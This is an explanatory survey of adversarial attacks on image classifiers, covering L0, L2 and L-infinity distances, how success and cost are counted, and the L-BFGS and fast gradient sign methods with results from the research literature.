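# Adversarial attacks under L0, L2 and L-infinity distance: algorithms, success rates and computational cost

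## Distance norms, attack goals and how cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Most research concerns images. After a few faint changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, a neural network that had recognised a horse labels the same picture a truck. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and Biggio and colleagues published similar findings the same year. The algorithms that construct such inputs are called attacks, though many people run them only to learn how a model behaves at its worst. Attacks search for failures directly, because random testing can miss rare ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have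 just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

Papers on adversarial attacks report how large a change each attack needed, how often it worked and how much computation it took. Their conventions for measuring these differ enough that two figures with the same name may not be comparable.

### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an image as a list of n numbers, written x. A greyscale 28-by-28 image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, has 3,072, because each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The network turns x into one score per class, called a logit, and Z(x) denotes all the logits together. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1 and are used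 as class probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label, C(x), is the class with the largest probability.

A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. In this example it is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes x, usually to raise the loss. Attacks mainly use the input gradient, a list of n numbers, one for each coordinate of the image, that give the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises.

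Computing that gradient requires access to the model's weights, and an attack with such access is called a white-box attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that assuming this access is realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse is not true.

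### What an attack aims for

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier's label C(x′) for the altered input x′ differs from the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) equals a class t that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder and, on some datasets, more informative. The usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, including both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that an untargeted attack may only swap one of these breeds for the other.

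Some target classes are much closer to an image than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for three ways of choosing t. In the average case, they pick a wrong class at random. In the best case, which is in effect a slow and careful untargeted attack, they attack every wrong class and keep the result with the smallest change. In the worst case, they keep the result with the largest change. Finding the best or worst case takes nine attacks per image on a ten-class problem and would take 999 on ImageNet, so there they sampled 100 target classes instead.

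Attacks also divide by what they hold fixed. With y for the correct label and δ for the perturbation, the difference x′ − x, the two problems are:

- Fixed-budget: maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum-norm: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y.

In both kinds of attack, every coordinate of x + δ must stay within the range of a valid image. ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under the attacker's chosen norm, and ε is the budget. Researchers measure a fixed-budget attack by its success rate, the share of inputs for which it finds an adversarial example within ε. Robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly, is 1 minus that rate. For minimum-norm attacks, researchers report the mean or median size of δ. A median of 0.2 means that the attack succeeds on half the inputs with a change of 0.2 or less.

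One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the success rate at every budget ε, which is the share of inputs whose perturbation δ is no larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack gives the success rate only at the ε it was run with, so it has to be run again at other values to trace the curve. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, runs fixed-budget attacks inside a search over ε to rank both kinds on one scale.

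An image that the model already misclassifies needs no perturbation. Cinà and colleagues count such images as successes, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals ordinary accuracy. Other researchers exclude them before the attack. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, counting them raises the success rate at a tiny budget from about zero to 20%.

An adversarial example with a perturbation of size 0.2 proves that the smallest such perturbation is no larger than 0.2. A failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might have succeeded. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore compete to find smaller perturbations, which lower the upper bound on that minimum.

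### The three norms

The Lp norms measure the size of a perturbation with one formula, ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three values of p dominate the literature:

- L0: the number of coordinates i with δᵢ ≠ 0.
- L2: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length.
- L∞ (L-infinity): the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|.

L∞ is the limit of the formula as p grows. L0 is called a norm but isn't one, since the formula breaks down at p = 0 and doubling δ doesn't change the number of nonzero coordinates. An L0 limit restricts only how many coordinates change, while an L∞ limit restricts only how much each one changes. L2 distance depends on both, and it can stay small when many coordinates change slightly.

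The first convention to check is the pixel scale. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, while networks usually take values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the file scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale. L2 distances also shrink by a factor of 255, while L0 counts don't change. Carlini and Wagner use the 0-to-1 scale, on which turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both L2 and L∞.

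Papers count L0 distance in two ways on colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, so the largest possible L0 distance on CIFAR-10 is 1,024. Others count each colour value separately, which raises the maximum to 3,072. An attack that changes all three colour values in ten pixels therefore has an L0 distance of 10 under the first rule and 30 under the second. L2 distances can also differ between papers. Carlini and Wagner describe theirs as "root-mean-square", but their formula doesn't include a mean. A paper that divided by the number of colour values inside the root would report CIFAR-10 distances about 55 times smaller.

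### The best direction under each norm

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −4, 0) and offset b = 1.5 outputs "A" when the score w·x + b is positive and "B" when it is negative. For the input x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the score is 1.5 − 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 1, so the output is A. An attack has to lower the score by 1 to reach the boundary, so it needs a perturbation δ with 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ = −1. Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and which one is smallest depends on the norm.

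| Norm to minimise | Smallest δ | Coordinates changed (L0) | Length (L2) | Largest change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.12, 0.16, 0) | 2 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| L∞ | (−1/7, 1/7, 0) | 2 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| L0 | (0, 0.25, 0) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each of the three brings the score to exactly 0, and a slightly longer step in the same direction flips the label.

For L2, the product w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so a step of given length lowers the score most when it points directly against w. The length of w is 5, so the step must have length 1/5, which gives δ = −w/25. Under L∞, every coordinate may move by up to ε, and coordinate i can lower the score by at most ε|wᵢ|. The best attack moves each coordinate with nonzero weight by the full ε against the sign of that weight. The total drop is ε(3 + 4) = 7ε, so ε = 1/7. The third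 coordinate has weight zero, so moving it does not change the score.

Under L0, the attack can change either coordinate alone, moving the first by 1/3 or the second by 1/4. Both options have an L0 distance of 1, but the coordinate with the larger weight needs a smaller change. This matters because pixel values are bounded. If the second coordinate had started at 0.9, with b raised to keep the score at 1, the necessary increase of 0.25 would have taken it past the maximum of 1, and the attack would have had to lower the first coordinate instead. When every coordinate has enough room, the rule is to change those with the largest weights.

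Hölder's inequality covers L2, L∞ and every norm between them. It bounds the drop in the score by ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖ᵣ, where 1/p + 1/r = 1, so an input with score s lies at Lp distance s/‖w‖ᵣ from the boundary. The norm with exponent r is the dual of the Lp norm, and *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses the same pairing to extend its analysis of linear classifiers to general norms. L2 is its own dual, which gives a distance of 1/5. The dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of absolute values, which gives 1/7. For a positive score s, the shortest step to the boundary has coordinates δᵢ = −s · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|ʳ⁻¹ / ‖w‖ᵣʳ. Wiyatno and colleagues give a step of this kind as part of the DeepFool attack. Setting r = 2 makes the step proportional to w, and setting r = 1 makes it proportional to the signs of w.

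Over a short enough distance, a deep network is approximately linear, and its input gradient g acts like the weight vector w of a linear model. To raise the loss, an L2 attack steps along g, an L∞ attack steps along sign(g), and an L0 attack changes the coordinates where g is largest in absolute value. The fast gradient sign method applies the L∞ rule once. Because g changes as x moves, stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

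The choice of norm thus determines both the direction of an attack and how it is scored. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L∞ "reasonable but arbitrary" and uses L2 so that the attack follows the direction of the gradient.

### How the norms bound one another

For any perturbation δ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √‖δ‖₀ · ‖δ‖∞. The L2 norm equals the upper bound when every changed coordinate moves by the same amount, as happens under the sign rule. A common L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Moving all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. The two perturbations are almost equal in L2, but the first changes the whole image faintly, with an L∞ norm of 0.031, while the second changes a single pixel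 conspicuously, with an L∞ norm of 1.

The ceiling on L2 length also grows with resolution. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values, so the same L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 12.2. An L2 figure from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to another.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, uses such distances to argue for L∞. One 7 and one 9 in MNIST are only 3.21 apart in L2, but they differ by 0.996 in at least one pixel. Noise that changes every pixel by 0.3 has an L2 length of 8.4 and leaves a digit readable. An L2 limit large enough to allow this noise would also allow the change from 7 to 9, while an L∞ limit of 0.3 allows only the noise. The argument works for MNIST, whose strokes are nearly black on white, but is weaker for photographs, where objects of different classes may differ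 only in intermediate shades.

### Counting the cost

A forward pass evaluates the network once, from image to logits. A backward pass computes one gradient. Benchmark papers count each pass as one query, so a plain gradient step uses two queries. Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 queries per image, which gives an attack of this kind the usual 1,000 steps. Papers on black-box attacks use "query" more narrowly, to mean one request to a model that returns only its output.

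Iteration counts are a poor measure of computational cost. Some attacks restart several times from random points, and others run an inner search for a good setting. An attack that needs the gradient of every class score takes ten backward passes per step on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet, unless it is limited to a few likely classes. The amount of computation can also differ between libraries for the same algorithm. Cinà and colleagues found versions of one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks that compute the gradients of two logits separately and subtract them, although a single backward pass on the difference would give the same result.

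Wall-clock time reflects two things that pass counts omit: the work between passes, such as trimming δ back to the budget, and how well the code uses the hardware. It also depends on the graphics card, the batch size and the programmer. The two measures can rank attacks differently. When Cinà and colleagues timed two L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the one with 1,530 passes took 709 seconds and the one with 1,996 took 278. Pass counts are easier to compare between laboratories, but they weight forward and backward passes equally even though a backward pass usually takes more computation.

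Computational cost matters most to people who must run attacks in bulk. The leading defence, adversarial training, attacks each batch of training images and teaches the network the correct labels for the results. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that, with the usual ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Making a defence slower to attack does not by itself make it more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that this holds even if one defence takes ten seconds to break and an otherwise equally robust one takes one second.

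### Whether the norms match what people see

The word "slightly" in the definition of an adversarial example refers to how people see the change, but an Lp norm measures only differences in pixel values. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

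Rotating or shifting a picture slightly hardly changes it for a viewer, but gives nearly every pixel a new value. For two such CIFAR-10 images that fooled a network, Sharif and colleagues report distances from the originals of at least 3,010 in L0 (maximum 3,072), 15.83 in L2 (maximum 55.43) and 0.87 in L∞ (maximum 1). Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting most images by a single pixel already produces a large change in any Lp norm.

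To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one per norm, with 399 participants in all. Some participants labelled untouched images, others labelled ordinary adversarial examples, and others labelled images designed to mislead people as well as the network. The last two groups saw images at about the same distance from the originals.

| Study | Untouched | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people |
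|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST, about 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10, distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. The L0 result is stark because a member of the team edited the digits by hand, and a few well-placed strokes turn one digit into another. The other two rows depend on large budgets. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the 1.74 that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, and they do not claim that the attacks in earlier papers produced visibly different images.

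Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 model within the usual budget of 8/255 and collected the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that it then misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 labelled these images. An image counted as still showing its original class if at least two of the four labels were correct or if one person was confident and correct, and 727 images failed this test. Assuming that people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, the researchers estimated average human accuracy at about 90%. The estimate is rough because there were only three human raters, all members of the research team. It is also specific to a network trained to resist attack, for which a successful perturbation often has to add some features of another class. Much fainter changes are enough to fool an ordinary network.

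In a behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen and colleagues found that no pixel norm from p = 0 to p = ∞ fits human perception. Neither did structural similarity (a standard index of image quality), earth mover's distance or distances inside a deep network. Sharif and colleagues had earlier found structural similarity scores of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly shifted copy of it. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality indices side by side, on the grounds that single indices disagree and that an optimiser can attack the indices themselves.

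Attacks can also use norms between the usual ones. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked nine network architectures on four datasets at values of p from 1 to 2. They found the best compromise between sparse and smooth changes at p between 1.3 and 1.5. They also object to L0 as a measure of sparsity, because a change too faint to see counts as much as a change from black to white. But their own sparsity and smoothness scores are also formulas, and the comparison involved no human viewers.

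The argument for keeping the norms is that they can be measured. Carlini and colleagues concede that a threat model based on Lp limits is "highly limited" and does not match real attackers well. But they argue that it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness, and that a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, is based on the same view that robustness to small Lp changes is necessary but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues argue that even this is the wrong test for security, since an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

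That dispute is about what robustness is worth, and it need not be settled to compare two attacks. If both are run on the same images and the same model under the same norm, the one that finds the smaller δ has searched better, however the result looks to a viewer. Perception does matter when robust accuracy is used to measure how far a model is from human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the model that scored 73.7% on all the test images scores 79.5% when the invalid ones are excluded.

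## L-BFGS: the first attack, a search for the smallest L2 change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the nearest image to which a network gives some other chosen label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as the first attack on deep neural network image classifiers. The description needs all of those words, because researchers had already attacked older kinds of classifier, such as the spam filter that Wiyatno and colleagues mention. In the vocabulary of norms and goals, it is a targeted minimum-norm attack under L2:

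- minimise ‖δ‖₂
- subject to C(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen label
- and with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The L-BFGS attack takes its name from the general-purpose solver it uses for the search. Carlini and Wagner's later attacks keep its formulation but use a different loss and a different solver.

### From a constraint to a penalty

A gradient-based optimiser cannot use the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because the label stays the same over a whole region and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A search that only goes downhill can also get stuck at a solution that is not the best, unless the problem is convex. Convex means roughly that the set of permitted solutions has no dents or holes and the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, show that the untargeted problem is not convex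 even for a linear classifier. The correctly labelled images fill a region with flat walls, and the attacker may leave through any of them, so a search can settle on one wall when another is nearer. Fixing the target makes the problem convex for a linear model but not for a deep network.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They kept the limits on pixel values and minimised

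c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t),

where the loss is small when the network gives t a high probability. The constant c sets the price of distance. Take again the linear classifier with w = (3, −4, 0) and an input with a score of 1, which lies at L2 distance 0.2 from the boundary between A and B. With B as the target, cross-entropy as the loss and the squared length of δ in the penalty, the best δ for three values of c is as follows.

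| c | Length of δ | Score after the change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.29 | A |
| 6.25 | 0.200 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 1 | 0.485 | −1.42 | B |

At c = 10, the distance term carries so much weight that the attack stops before the label flips. At c = 1, the attack succeeds, but with a change more than twice as large as necessary. The attacker wants the largest c at which the label still flips, and has to find it by trial because it differs from image to image. Szegedy and colleagues ask instead for the "minimum c > 0" that works. That is correct when the constant multiplies the loss, as Tabacof and Valle write it, but not when it multiplies the distance.

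Szegedy and colleagues add that the method would give the exact answer for a convex loss. On a plot of the lowest loss that a perturbation of each length can reach, minimising c times the length plus the loss amounts to raising a straight line of slope −c until it touches the curve. If the loss is convex, so is the curve, and every point on it touches a line of some slope, including the point where the label flips. The curve for a deep network may bulge upward in places, and the line never touches it there. If the smallest successful change lies in such a bulge, no value of c finds it. As c falls, the solution jumps from a change that is too short to one that is longer than necessary. The solver may also stop at a local minimum instead of finding the best change for a given c.

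Convexity is enough to guarantee the smallest change only when there are two classes. Cross-entropy falls when any rival class loses score, but reaching the nearest image labelled t only requires t to outscore the strongest rivals. The penalty therefore moves δ slightly away from the smallest change, even for a linear model with ten classes.

Szegedy and colleagues write the penalty as c|r|, where r is the perturbation, but Carlini and Wagner and the 2019 review later restate it with the squared L2 norm. Away from δ = 0 the two forms have the same candidate solutions, since a constant c on the plain norm has the same effect as c/(2‖δ‖) on the square. In the example above, 6.25 on the square corresponds to 2.5 on the plain norm. Values of c are therefore not comparable between papers that use different forms. The square also has a practical advantage at the original image, where δ = 0, because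 it is smooth there and the plain norm has no gradient.

### What the solver does

Ordinary gradient descent uses only the gradient, which gives the downhill direction but not how far to go. Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, provides that information. The full matrix of curvatures has n² entries, or about 21 billion for the 146,523 input values of the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates curvature by comparing gradients at successive points. L-BFGS is the limited-memory version. Instead of the full matrix, it stores a few recent pairs, each containing a step and the resulting change in gradient. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, or about 4.4 million numbers.

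Pixel values need a version that respects limits, which Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, describe. Zhu, Byrd and colleagues distribute the code as L-BFGS-B. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. From the current value, gradient and stored pairs, build a quadratic model of the objective, a bowl that approximates it near the current image.
2. Move downhill on the model. When a pixel reaches 0 or 1, hold it there and let the others continue, until the model stops falling.
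3. Keep the pixels that have reached a limit fixed and minimise the model over the rest, cutting the move short if it would cross another limit.
4. Go towards the resulting point, shortening the step until the true objective falls by enough.
5. Compute the gradient at the new image, store the new pair and normally discard the oldest.

Only the last two steps run the network. The rest is arithmetic that grows in proportion to the number of pixels and usually takes much less compute than a pass through a deep model.

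### Counting the passes

The number of gradient evaluations needed to attack one image is the number in each solver run multiplied by the number of values of c. Tabacof and Valle's version allows at most 150 iterations per run. Each iteration takes at least one forward and one backward pass, and more if step 4 shortens the move, so a run that uses all its iterations takes at least 300 passes.

Tabacof and Valle's search begins with a tiny constant on the loss and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then halves the interval between failure and success until the interval is narrower than the starting constant. If success comes after k doublings, the search needs 2k + 1 runs. Starting from 0.001 and succeeding at 1.024 would take 21 runs and up to 6,300 passes if no step had to be shortened, about three times the 2,000 queries that Cinà and colleagues allow in their benchmark. To reduce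 the number of passes, Tabacof and Valle start each run from the last solution, so many runs should finish early. The halving also assumes that an attack which succeeds at one constant succeeds at every larger one, which need not hold for a deep network.

### Distortions in the 2013 experiments

Szegedy and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network. The largest network had about a billion weights and was trained on YouTube images, with a car detector added on top. They also show altered photographs that AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labels "ostrich" whatever the original subject. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065.

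Distortion is √(Σδᵢ²/n), the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. A distortion of 0.0065 is a typical change of less than two steps per value on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. On MNIST, where n is 784, multiplying the distortion by 28 gives the L2 length. Fooling the networks with two hidden layers took distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or lengths of 1.6 and 1.8. Fooling the linear classifier with the lightest weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small, took a similar distortion of 0.062. Heavier decay raised the distortion needed. It reached 0.14 for the model with the heaviest decay, but that model also misclassified about 20% of unmodified test digits.

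Attempts to repeat these measurements have found larger distortions. *Persistent Classification* (2024) repeats the MNIST experiment with 300 adversarial examples per network and reports 0.086 and 0.087 for the two-hidden-layer designs, a third to a half more than in 2013. For the linear models it reports 0.123 to 0.278, roughly double. Bell's dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), includes the same results and also reports 0.089 from 900 examples on the larger of the two designs. The 2013 networks used sigmoid units, while the later ones used rectified linear units and were less accurate. Differences in the search for c could also contribute. In both 2013 and 2024, linear models needed more distortion under heavier decay. In 2024 even the linear model with the least decay needed more than the two-hidden-layer networks, whereas in 2013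 it needed about the same. The new experiments also found distortions of 0.09 to 0.12 for convolutional networks on MNIST, which Szegedy and colleagues had not tested.

The distortions L-BFGS finds are upper bounds on the smallest possible change, and other searches have found smaller ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared L-BFGS with their own method, DeepFool, on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that the L-BFGS perturbations were 4% to 30% longer. Part of that gap may come from the choice of target, since DeepFool can move toward whichever class is closest.

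### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each MNIST network on the adversarial examples made for the others. The table shows the percentage each network got wrong. The linear models differ in weight decay, and the autoencoder is a classifier on top of features that a network learned by reconstructing its input. The last two rows give baselines for random noise and untouched training images.

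| Examples made for | Linear, 10⁻⁴ | Linear, 10⁻² | Linear, 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, 10⁻² | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200-200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
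| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| No change | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The linear model with the heaviest decay misclassifies 21.2% of its training images even before they are altered, so most of the figures in its column reflect little or no transfer. The two networks with hidden layers make no errors on unaltered images, so their columns are easier to interpret. Examples made for the 200-200 network fool the 100-100 network 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the 100-100 network fool the 200-200 network only 6.6% of the time. Nearly half of the examples made for the heavily decayed linear model fool each network, but they have more than twice the distortion of examples made for either network. Random noise with a distortion of 0.3 caused errors on only about 5% of images, so the size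 of the distortion alone does not explain the result.

A second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two differently shaped networks on one half and a third network on the other, and altered test images. Examples made for one of the first two, the 100-100 network, fooled the other 26.2% of the time. They fooled the third network, which also had the 100-100 shape, 5.9% of the time, while random noise of similar size fooled it 2.4% of the time. When the researchers scaled the same perturbations up by about two thirds, to a distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise at that level caused under 3% errors.

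The jump occurs because a minimum-norm attack stops as soon as the image crosses one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. The low transfer rates at minimum size therefore reflect the attack's goal as much as the networks. An attacker who wants examples that also fool other networks should accept a larger change.

### Why the cost mattered

Szegedy and colleagues also mixed a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training data of a small 100-100 network, and its test error fell below 1.2%. Weight decay alone gave 1.6%, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave about 1.3%. Test error improved only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images.

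They did not take training on adversarial examples much further. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it was not practical at the time because the attack needed "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop". The examples become outdated as the weights change, so the search has to be repeated throughout training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed L-BFGS on a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration. It took more than 2 seconds per image for a small fully connected MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They give no time for ImageNet and say that the method does not scale to large datasets. At those speeds, generating one adversarial example per training image would take at least 33 hours for MNIST's 60,000 images and four weeks for CIFAR-10's 50,000. The fast gradient sign method,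 which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in its place, took 10 and 180 milliseconds per image on the same two networks, or ten minutes and two and a half hours for the same training sets.

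## The fast gradient sign method: one gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the L-BFGS search with a formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moves every coordinate by ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Unlike L-BFGS, FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, and it uses the L∞ norm.

### Deriving the step

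With g as the input gradient at x, the loss close to x is approximately a linear function of the perturbation:

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

As with the three-weight linear classifier, the sum is largest within an L∞ budget when every coordinate moves by the full ε according to the sign of gᵢ, and within an L2 budget when δ points along g. The attack therefore has these forms:

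- Untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y))
- Targeted at class t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss(x, t))
- Untargeted under L2: x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The targeted form has a minus sign because the attacker wants to lower the loss for t. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often set t to the class with the lowest predicted probability. The L2 form steps along g itself, scaled to length ε. In each case, the attacker then clips any pixel values outside the valid range.

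### Why small changes add up

FGSM raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. If the n gradient coordinates have average absolute value m, the increase is εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing one coordinate raises the linearised loss by about 0.0003, while changing all 3,072 raises it by about 0.96.

Random noise of the same size increases the loss far less because the effects of the individual coordinate changes mostly cancel. If each coordinate moves by ε in a random direction, the expected change in the linearised loss is zero and its typical size is ε‖g‖₂. When all the gradient coordinates are about the same size, the sign step has √n times that effect, or 28 times on MNIST and about 55 times on CIFAR-10.

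The product εmn grows in proportion to the number of coordinates only if m stays the same. A network for larger images may spread its sensitivity over more pixels, each with a smaller gradient, and the product then grows more slowly or not at all. The formula shows that small changes to many pixels can add up, but it does not prove that larger images are easier to attack.

### The cost of one step

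Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and checking whether the label changed takes another forward pass. The direction of the perturbation does not depend on ε, so an attacker who wants a small perturbation can test each new ε with one more forward pass. If success at one ε implies success at every larger one, binary search finds the smallest successful ε among the 32 values from 1/255 to 32/255 in about five extra passes.

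That condition can fail. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with the one-step method aimed at the least likely class. The network's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at ε = 2/255 and 27.2% at 8/255, then rose to 29.5% at 16/255. A longer step can go past the region where the network mislabels the image, so a careful search includes smaller steps.

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of network. The error column gives the share of altered test images that each network misclassified, and confidence is the average probability it assigned to its wrong answers.

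| Model | Data | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF unit responds strongly only to inputs near a stored point, so the RBF network's confidence, which averaged 60.6% on ordinary test images, fell sharply when FGSM moved an image away from such points.

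The budgets are large by later standards. An ε of 0.25 on MNIST allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 7, about four times what L-BFGS needed on Szegedy and colleagues' small MNIST networks. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed data, not pixel values, and ε was a fifth of that data's standard deviation of about 0.5.

### Are networks vulnerable because they are too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear, while some researchers at the time blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose units such as maxout and the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. This near-linearity also lets an attacker add up thousands of small effects.

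On a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a given L-infinity limit. A logistic regression that classified 3s and 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after a step of 0.25. For deep networks, the evidence of linearity was indirect. As ε varied along the gradient-sign direction for one digit, a maxout network's logits changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks that all approximate the same linear classifier should make the same mistakes. When examples made for a maxout network also fooled a plain softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network.

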